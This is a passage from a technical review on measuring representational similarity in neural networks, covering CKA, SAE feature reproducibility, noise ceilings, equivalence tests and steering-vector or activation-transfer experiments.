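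Armenta made 50 such copies of each network and compared each copy's last hidden layer with the original's on 25,000 images. The table gives the debiased CKA, along with the scores for pairs that should be less similar.

| Pair | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Network and its rescaled copy | 0.90–0.94 |
| Two networks with different architectures | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture | 0.01–0.06 |
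| Trained network and its rescaled copy, with the images shuffled | below 0.001 |

CKA clearly separates the copies from the other pairs, but the copies still score below 1. A team that required a CKA of 0.95 to call two networks functionally the same would reject networks whose outputs are identical. The scores for untrained networks and shuffled images come from only 2,048 images and have no confidence intervals, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

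More data would not raise the copies' scores, because the rescaling changed the distances between images. CKA is sensitive to these changes, whereas CCA would score every copy at exactly 1. So whether a score of 0.90 is a failure of the measure depends on whether the claim is about the function or the geometry.

CKA scores of 0.90 to 0.94 are not a general ceiling either, because factors closer to 1 would have raised them and a wider range of factors would have lowered them. A positive control should include changes of the kind and size considered irrelevant to the claim.

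### How many SAE features reappear under a new seed?

Researchers usually repeat a sparse autoencoder by training it again on the same activations with a new seed. They commonly count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, a feature's best match among 16,384 uniformly random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14.

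A cosine of 0.7 is a low standard for sameness. Two vectors with this cosine are 46 degrees apart, and only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other. Matches at this standard also don't always carry over from one pair to the next, as they would if the features were really the same. A feature in one run can match a feature in a second run, which matches another in a third, even though the first and third are perpendicular.

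Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature had a match in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs), and 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, which is a useful ceiling for other comparisons. If SAEs trained on two different datasets share 60% of their features, the team should compare that figure with 75%, not 100%.

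The stable and unstable shares depend on how one trains the SAE. When only 32 features could be active at once instead of 64, 62% of features were stable and 5% unstable, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, after which further training had little effect. The stable share fell sharply for SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2, so the method does not find recurring features in every set of activations.

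A stricter definition of a match can give much lower figures. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 2% of features were shared under Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, which uses both encoder and decoder vectors. With a penalty on large weights, about 35% of the features that remained in use were shared.

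The number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. In the setting with 40 active features, the penalty reduced the number of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699. If the overall percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same benefit, but they did not test this.

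Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the measured similarity depends on the threshold. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 67% of the features, but only 2% also had both cosines above 0.7. Getting the same partner both ways is weak evidence that two features share a meaning. In one pair from another SAE, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the automatic description of the first feature mentioned medical topics, and the description of the second mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

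With 50 million tokens, the share of strict matches rose to 29%. To tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the smaller dataset, we would need to know the share of strict matches between two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds, which would serve as a ceiling.

Other results suggest that many features are robust. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Features that were active on more texts were more likely to reappear.

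| What changed between SAEs | Requirement for a match | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (GPT-2) | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Seed (Pythia-70M, no weight penalty) | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines above 0.7 | under 2% |
| Amount of data (Gemma-2-2B, 50 million or 500 million tokens) | same partner by encoder and decoder | 83% |
| Amount of data (same SAEs) | same partner, both cosines above 0.7 | 29% |
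| Number of features (embedding models) | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs | about 70% |

These percentages measure different things in different models, so they do not contradict each other. A statement such as "30% of SAE features are reproducible" means little without the matching rule and the type of repeat.

### Subspaces that recur without their features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features in GPT-2 also accounted for much of the unstable features in other runs. These directions did so almost as well as the other runs' own main directions, so the unstable features were not simply noise.

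They reproduced this pattern in a simulation where they knew the true features. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the 80 features, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of axes describe the same plane, and each run found a different pair.

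This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, though the team notes that it doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way. The real subspaces are also large. By one measure, GPT-2's unstable features use about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length. Comparing each run with itself gives the ceiling, but finding the chance level also requires a comparison with random subspaces.

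A team making a claim about the subspace should compute the ceiling for a subspace measure such as principal angles. That ceiling does not show whether the unstable features have similar effects on the model's output.

### Why one test is enough

TOST checks for differences in both directions, but two representations cannot be more similar than two estimates of the same one. The only way to fail is to be too far below the ceiling, so one of the two tests is enough. If s is the observed similarity, c the ceiling and δ the equivalence margin, the null hypothesis is that the true similarity score is at most c − δ. The test statistic is

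z = (s − c + δ) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of s − c. With a large sample, the researcher can declare practical equivalence at the 5% level if z is at least 1.645.

The ceiling is itself an estimate, so SE has to include its uncertainty. One way to do this is to resample the texts many times, recomputing both the similarity and the reliabilities each time. The observed score can be slightly above the ceiling by chance. If it is far above, the two estimates probably share errors or the team has underestimated a reliability.

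Neuroscientists often run the opposite test, for whether a model is significantly below the ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that a model cannot be rejected if it is not significantly below the ceiling, and that researchers would need more data to reveal any remaining shortcomings.

The same margin also means different things at different noise levels. With a ceiling of 0.85, a score 0.05 below the ceiling corresponds to a true cosine of 0.94. With a ceiling of 0.50, it corresponds to a true cosine of 0.90. To apply the same standard to every comparison, a team should set the margin for the true cosine and multiply it by the ceiling.

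### A worked example

In this invented example, a team computes two honesty directions from separate datasets in a layer with 4,096 neurons. Their cosine is 0.60. As a related-concept control, the team also computes the cosine between the first honesty direction and a confidence direction, which is 0.50. The reliabilities of the honesty directions are 0.90 and 0.80, so the noise ceiling is √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85. The team sets a margin of 0.05 below the ceiling, and the standard error is 0.02.

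| Reference point | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.00 |
| Related-concept control | 0.50 |
| Observed | 0.60 |
| Lowest true score that counts as equivalent | 0.80 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.85 |

The two directions are clearly related. Cosines between uniformly random directions in this layer have a standard deviation of 1/64, so the observed cosine is 38 standard deviations above chance.

The pair fails the equivalence test, because z = (0.60 − 0.85 + 0.05)/0.02 = −10, far below the required 1.645. The 95% interval for its distance below the ceiling, 0.21 to 0.29, lies entirely beyond the margin of 0.05, so the data show that the directions differ by more than the team considers negligible. Correcting for noise gives a true cosine of 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

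More data would not support the claim. With four times as many texts in each dataset, the reliabilities would rise to about 0.97 and 0.94 and the expected cosine to 0.68, but the ceiling would also rise, to 0.96.

The comparison with the control needs the same correction. If the confidence direction has a reliability of 0.90, its corrected cosine with the first honesty direction is 0.50/0.90 = 0.56, well below 0.71. If its reliability is only 0.60, the ceiling is 0.73 and the corrected cosine is 0.68. In that case, most of the apparent gap between honesty and confidence came from a noisier estimate of confidence.

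## Can two representations have the same effects and still differ?

Most of the comparisons so far have scored activations, or directions computed from them. SAE features that point the same way can have different effects when removed, although researchers often expect representations that look alike to affect the network's output in the same way. Very different steering vectors can change a model's behaviour equally, so researchers can be wrong when they conclude, as they often do, that two interventions with the same effect acted on the same representation.

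### Vectors with no effect on the output

Suppose we add a small vector v to a layer's activations. The model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, change by approximately Jv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes when each neuron's activation increases slightly. If another vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. All the vectors n with this property form the null space of J.

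In the invented two-neuron network from the first section, the output depends on the sentiment neuron but not the length neuron. Steering with (4, 0) therefore has the same effect as steering with (4, 100), even though the cosine between these vectors is only 0.04.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument to claim that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. They call two vectors equivalent if both produce the same output for every prompt and steering strength.

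The argument does not quite establish this. J depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. To have no effect on any prompt, n would have to be in the null space of J for all of them. A language model also has more tokens in its vocabulary than neurons in a layer, so J need not have a null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts, as evidence that the null space is large. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found at most 63 out of 4,096. But 200 activation vectors cannot vary along more than 199 directions in any model. A change along a direction could also affect the output even if the activations did not vary noticeably along it, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

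Two different vectors can have the same effect on a measured behaviour even without a null space. If researchers measure only how formal the steered text is, then for small changes, the effect of v on the average formality score is g·v, where g lists how much the score changes with each neuron. Every vector with the same value of g·v has the same effect. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, this condition leaves 4,095 dimensions free, and k measured behaviours leave at least 4,096 − k. Researchers can therefore learn very little about which vector was used from its effect on one behaviour. They can narrow the possibilities by measuring many behaviours, including some that the vector should not affect.

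### Random additions to a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector to it and used classifiers to score the trait in texts steered with the original vector and with the sum.

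They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated any absolute value below 0.2 as equivalent. d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen over ten random vectors.

These figures are close to what two identical vectors would produce. With 100 texts per condition, d has a standard error of about 0.14 if the texts are independent, so its absolute value would average about 0.11 by chance. However, they did not run TOST, and even a comparison with a d of exactly zero would have failed it, because the 90% interval would run from −0.23 to 0.23. Pairing the texts by prompt could narrow that interval.

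Another experiment compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was never more than about 0.25. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19.

That result is odd, because reversing a steering vector should roughly reverse its effect, and a cosine of −0.54 means that the second vector partly opposes the first. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method doesn't ensure that the component points towards the trait. Two vectors that hardly change sentiment would also produce similar scores, so the comparison is informative only if each vector has a clear effect relative to no steering.

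The results were less close when Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether equivalence holds after a change of topic or genre. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d was about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the high variance of the classifier scores, but d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so high variance alone would not make it large.

### An unequal comparison with random vectors

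To check whether the classifiers had missed anything, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits directly. They report that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as adding a random vector of the same length. They interpret this as evidence that perpendicular additions are unusually harmless.

The two conditions are not directly comparable. In the first, the model receives v plus a perpendicular vector w. In the second, a random vector replaces v, which also removes v's own effect on the logits.

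Suppose v alone moves the logits by a distance a, w moves them by b, and the two movements are perpendicular. Adding w to v then moves the logits by b, but replacing v with a vector like w moves them by √(a² + b²). If a and b are equal, the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, although the output is just as sensitive to w as to v. The reported distances fit this formula well:

| Model and trait | Adding v (a) | Adding w to v (b) | Replacing v, predicted | Replacing v, measured |
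|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 163.6 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 135.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 239.1 | 226.7 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 147.0 | 128.0 |

The prediction is within about 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten model-trait combinations, so the low ratios need no special explanation.

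The same figures show that the perpendicular vectors were not in the null space. In Qwen, they moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did, and in Llama 54% to 84% as far. Some of this movement may not affect the probabilities, which stay the same when every logit rises by the same amount. Still, the experiments mainly support the weaker claim that many vectors have the same effect on one measured trait but differ in their other effects.

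### Steering vectors and SAE features

If many vectors can produce a behaviour, the one researchers find need not match the representation the network normally uses. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* by decomposing steering vectors into SAE features. If a vector for a concept encodes that concept, the concept's feature should be among the vector's strongest.

The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT. For every combination of method and layer, the right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly above chance. For example, 20 features picked at random from an SAE with 16,384 features would include the right one 0.12% of the time.

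The vectors that Shukla optimised by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were almost orthogonal to the SAE features for their concepts. The first section gave a similar example, in which nearly orthogonal vectors had comparable effects on chain-of-thought faithfulness. Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to match the SAE features better, but most of the match came from features for formatting and syntax.

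A recovery rate this low is unlikely to be noise, but it could reflect a problem with the SAE instead of the steering vectors. A steering vector is often a difference between activations, so it may need negative amounts of some features, which most SAEs cannot represent. The label of the "right" feature may also be wrong, and many features do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. A useful positive control would decompose differences between texts that are known to activate a particular feature and measure how often the method recovers it.

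### The same CKA for a correct and a broken map

Conversely, two representations can be highly similar without having the same effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies tests that accept a claim too easily, including one from physics. Scientists often want to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and one test of such a description is whether its current values predict its future values. A description that assigns zero to every state predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. It failed on all 129 when the test also required it to preserve measurable properties of the system.

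The team then fitted linear maps from one language model's activations to another's, using four pairs of layers from models in the Pythia family and half of the texts. On the other half, they computed R², the share of the variance in the second model's activations that the map predicts, and the CKA between the two models. They accepted a map if either score exceeded 0.5.

They also constructed five null candidates for each pair, maps that should not carry one model's representation into the other. For example, they rotated the fitted map at random. CKA stayed at 0.61 because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map. R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, much worse than always predicting the average activation.

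Finally, they tested whether the maps preserve effects. They took the difference between two activations in the first model, added it at one token, and added the mapped difference at the same token in the second model. They correlated the resulting changes in the two models' next-token predictions and accepted a map if the correlation exceeded 0.2. The table gives medians over the four pairs.

| Map | R² | CKA | Accepted by R² or CKA | Correlation of effects |
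|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Real, then rotated at random | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted to random activations with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

Of the 20 null candidates, 12 passed the score-based test, but none passed the intervention test, which all four real maps passed. The same pattern held in ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, where 12 of 15 null candidates passed the score-based test and none passed the intervention test.

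Most of the false acceptances came from CKA, which on its own accepted 12 of the 20 null candidates for the Pythia models, while R² accepted two. CKA wasn't meant to check a particular map, so the problem is more with how researchers use it than with the measure itself. R² isn't sufficient either, since a map fitted on disjoint text had a median R² of 0.65 but transferred no effects.

The intervention test also requires a correlation of only 0.2, which is far from equality. Correlation ignores size, so effects ten times too large could still correlate perfectly. The real maps scored much higher than the threshold, but the test was designed to distinguish them from null candidates, not to show practical equivalence.

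### SAE features that match a concept without affecting it

The study's experiments on SAE features had another problem, which the null candidates did not reveal. Researchers often label a feature by the tokens on which it is active. The team measured enrichment, which is how much more often a given token comes next when the feature is active than overall, and accepted a label if enrichment exceeded 4.

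This test rejected all 16 null candidates, which included random directions and features that were almost never active. They were easy to reject because none had an enrichment above 1.2. The noisy copies of real features also scored this low, whereas the originals scored between 137 and 187.

The team then tested whether the labelled features affect the model's predictions of their own tokens. They took the 150 most enriched features in each of four layers, subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations, and measured how much the loss rose where the labelled token came next and how much it rose elsewhere. A feature passed if the loss rose significantly more for its own token. Each feature had up to three control features with similar activity but a different label.

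Of the 405 features the team could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a feature is related to a token, but ablation did not support more than half the labels.

As a positive control, the team ablated the direction that most increases the token's logit according to the gradient. Removing that direction should harm predictions of the token more than other predictions.

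| Model and layer | Features that passed | Matched controls that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

The positive control failed in both layers of Pythia-410M. In layer 8, ablating the direction nearly always harmed other predictions more. The control itself may be flawed, because the gradient describes the effect of slightly increasing a direction, while ablation removes whatever amount is present, which may be negative. Either way, the number of real effects the test missed in those layers is unknown.

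In the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls, and 40% of the features passed. If the test missed effects in the features as rarely as it did in the controls, missed effects would explain only a few of the failures. But features may have weaker effects than directions chosen for their influence on the token, and the test would miss weaker effects more often.

The result also depends on the intervention. When the team activated features where they are normally inactive, 65% of the features helped the model predict their token, and 30% passed neither test. This second intervention had no matched controls.

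The team fixed the main comparison in advance but changed several parts of the analysis after the first run, including the definition of a feature's label. The pass rates in the first run were 46% for the features and 7% for the controls, so the conclusion does not seem to depend on these changes. It does depend somewhat on how 191 features are counted, because their tokens were too rare to test. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. If all 191 counted as failures, the pass rate would be 31%.

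A shared label is therefore weak evidence that two features have the same effect. If two SAEs each have a feature that activates before the same token, one feature may influence the prediction while the other only correlates with it.

### Removing a feature and its match in another SAE

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly compared the effects of matched features in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their seed, then paired their features by the cosine between decoder vectors.

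For each pair, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If these changes are δ₁ and δ₂, the error is

‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²,

with both parts summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first. Li fixed this margin before measuring the three settings. Unlike a correlation, the error also increases if one effect is larger than the other.

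Each setting had 2,560 pairs. A strong match is one where both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.7.

| Encoder and layer | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Pass rate, all pairs | Pass rate, strong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% | 89% |

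No weak match passed, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs Li made by swapping matches between features, so passing by accident must be very rare. But many strong matches failed too, including 208 of the 512 in layer 6 of DINOv2. The SAEs there had an average of 552 features active at once, far more than in the other settings, which may partly explain the low pass rate.

Li also included two checks with known answers. In the first, Li reordered and rescaled the features in a copy of each SAE without changing their contributions, and all 640 pairs passed. In the second, the copy kept every decoder vector but exchanged the encoder vectors, so the features pointed the same way but were active on different tokens. None of the 640 pairs passed, although every pair had a decoder cosine of 1.

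The second check shows why comparing directions is not enough, since the features' strengths matter too. At the layer where the researcher removes the features, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can meet the margin at that layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, gives an error of at least 0.51 even if the features are active on exactly the same tokens.

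A rule that applies the 0.25 margin at this layer, without running the rest of the encoder, predicted the wrong result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the two cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the margin rule after seeing the results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on a second sample of features.

In one of its mistakes, a pair had an error of 0.178 where Li removed the features but 0.451 at the output. The same disagreement appeared on new images. The later layers had apparently amplified a small difference.

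A feature might also fail because the second SAE divides its role among several features. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the original feature's contribution. In the most favourable setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Li's result suggests that a shared subspace, like the one GPT-2's unstable features span, may not be enough to reproduce an ablation, because the features also have to be active on the same tokens.

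### Moving activations from one model to another

A more ambitious test is to insert one model's activations into another and see whether the second model can use them. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried this with questions that require combining several facts. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's. After they scaled the activations to length one, the translated and real activations had an average cosine of about 0.97.

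They then inserted translated activations into the larger model while it answered 396 questions:

| Activations in the larger model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own, reinserted by the same method | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
| Translated and rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.6% |
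| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

Replacing the model's activations almost completely destroyed its ability to answer. Translated activations were about as harmful when they came from the wrong question. Adding a small translated vector made no clear difference (95% interval: −0.4 to 1.3 percentage points). With a margin of 2 points, adding the vector would count as practically equivalent to doing nothing, although the interval was calculated as if three runs on the same questions were independent.

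The cosine of 0.97 is hard to judge on its own, because the cosine between a translated activation and the larger model's activation for a different question may also be high.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used three models from different developers and trained a small network to translate a question's activation from one model to another. Among 20 candidate questions, the translated activation was closest to the correct question's activation 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

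Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activation into the second model after the prompt "Answer:" and let the model write freely. The transfer counted as successful if the text's representation was closest to that of the original question. The control used the activation for a different question.

| Models | Right question identified from activations | Success after insertion | Control |
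|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The translations given to Mistral were just as accurate by the first measure but had no detectable effect on its text. Even the successful transfers seemed to carry only a general topic. For example, an activation for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led Phi-3 to write about how many legs animals have.

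This is weak evidence in both directions. The one positive result rests on seven successes in 30 trials (ten questions with three random seeds each) and has a corrected p-value of 0.047. With questions as the unit of analysis, the uncorrected p-value would be 0.016 if the successes came from seven different questions, but 0.25 if they came from only three. According to the paper, AI agents wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the text.

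### One SAE for several models

Researchers can learn one set of features for several models from the start, instead of translating between the models afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on four language models with about a billion parameters each. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as feature 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four.

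The shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When the team encoded a text with one model and decoded the result into another model's activations, the shared SAE still explained 74.9% of the variance on average. The models therefore contain much of the same information about the texts, in a form that these simple encoders and decoders can translate from one model to another.

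Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features for reconstructing the other models' activations. A fairer test selects the active features separately for each model. In that test, the strengths of the shared features still correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the strengths of features from separate SAEs that were matched afterwards.

Researchers could test whether a shared feature does the same thing in two models by ablating it in both and comparing the changes in their predictions. Li made a similar comparison between two SAEs on one encoder. Reconstructing another model's activations does not show that the feature has the same effect in both.

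### Which sense of sameness each intervention tests

The interventions in this section test different senses of sameness, and each can succeed despite differences of another kind:

| Intervention | Sense of sameness it tests | Difference that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Steer one model with two vectors | Same output, on the behaviours measured | The vectors may be perpendicular |
| Ablate two matched SAE features | Same output, on the inputs tested | Later layers may hide a difference in direction |
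| Add a change in one model and the mapped change in another | Equality up to the proposed map, for changes that affect the output | Parts that do not affect the output may differ |
| Replace one model's activations with another's | Same information, in a form the receiving model can use | Distances between inputs may differ |
| Decode one model's features into another's activations | Same information, for that decoder | The models may use the information differently |

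None of these tests for equal coordinates. For that, researchers have to compare the directions themselves with their noise ceiling.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the representations are only one of several things that could be at fault. Zhang and Xin's experiment rules out some explanations but not others:

| Possible reason for the failure | Check | Result |
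|---|---|---|
| The method of insertion disrupts the model | Reinsert the model's own activations | Accuracy did not change |
| The translated activations have the wrong length | Rescale them | Accuracy stayed below 1% |
| The larger model gains nothing from a message | Send the smaller model's text instead | Text did not help either (8.3%) |
| The map loses details that later layers need | Fit the map to the larger model's predictions | Left for future work |

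The most important result is that the text messages failed. The larger model had already read the whole question and its context when it received the activations, so even a perfect translation might have told it nothing new. The larger model's accuracy was also below 10%, which suggests that it could make little use of any information. We therefore can't conclude that the two models represent the questions differently.

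A positive control would make such failures more informative. Armenta's rescaled networks, from the previous section, would work because we know the correct map between their activations and those of the original networks. If a method cannot learn that map and transfer activations between a network and its rescaled copy, its failure on two different models is not evidence that those models differ.
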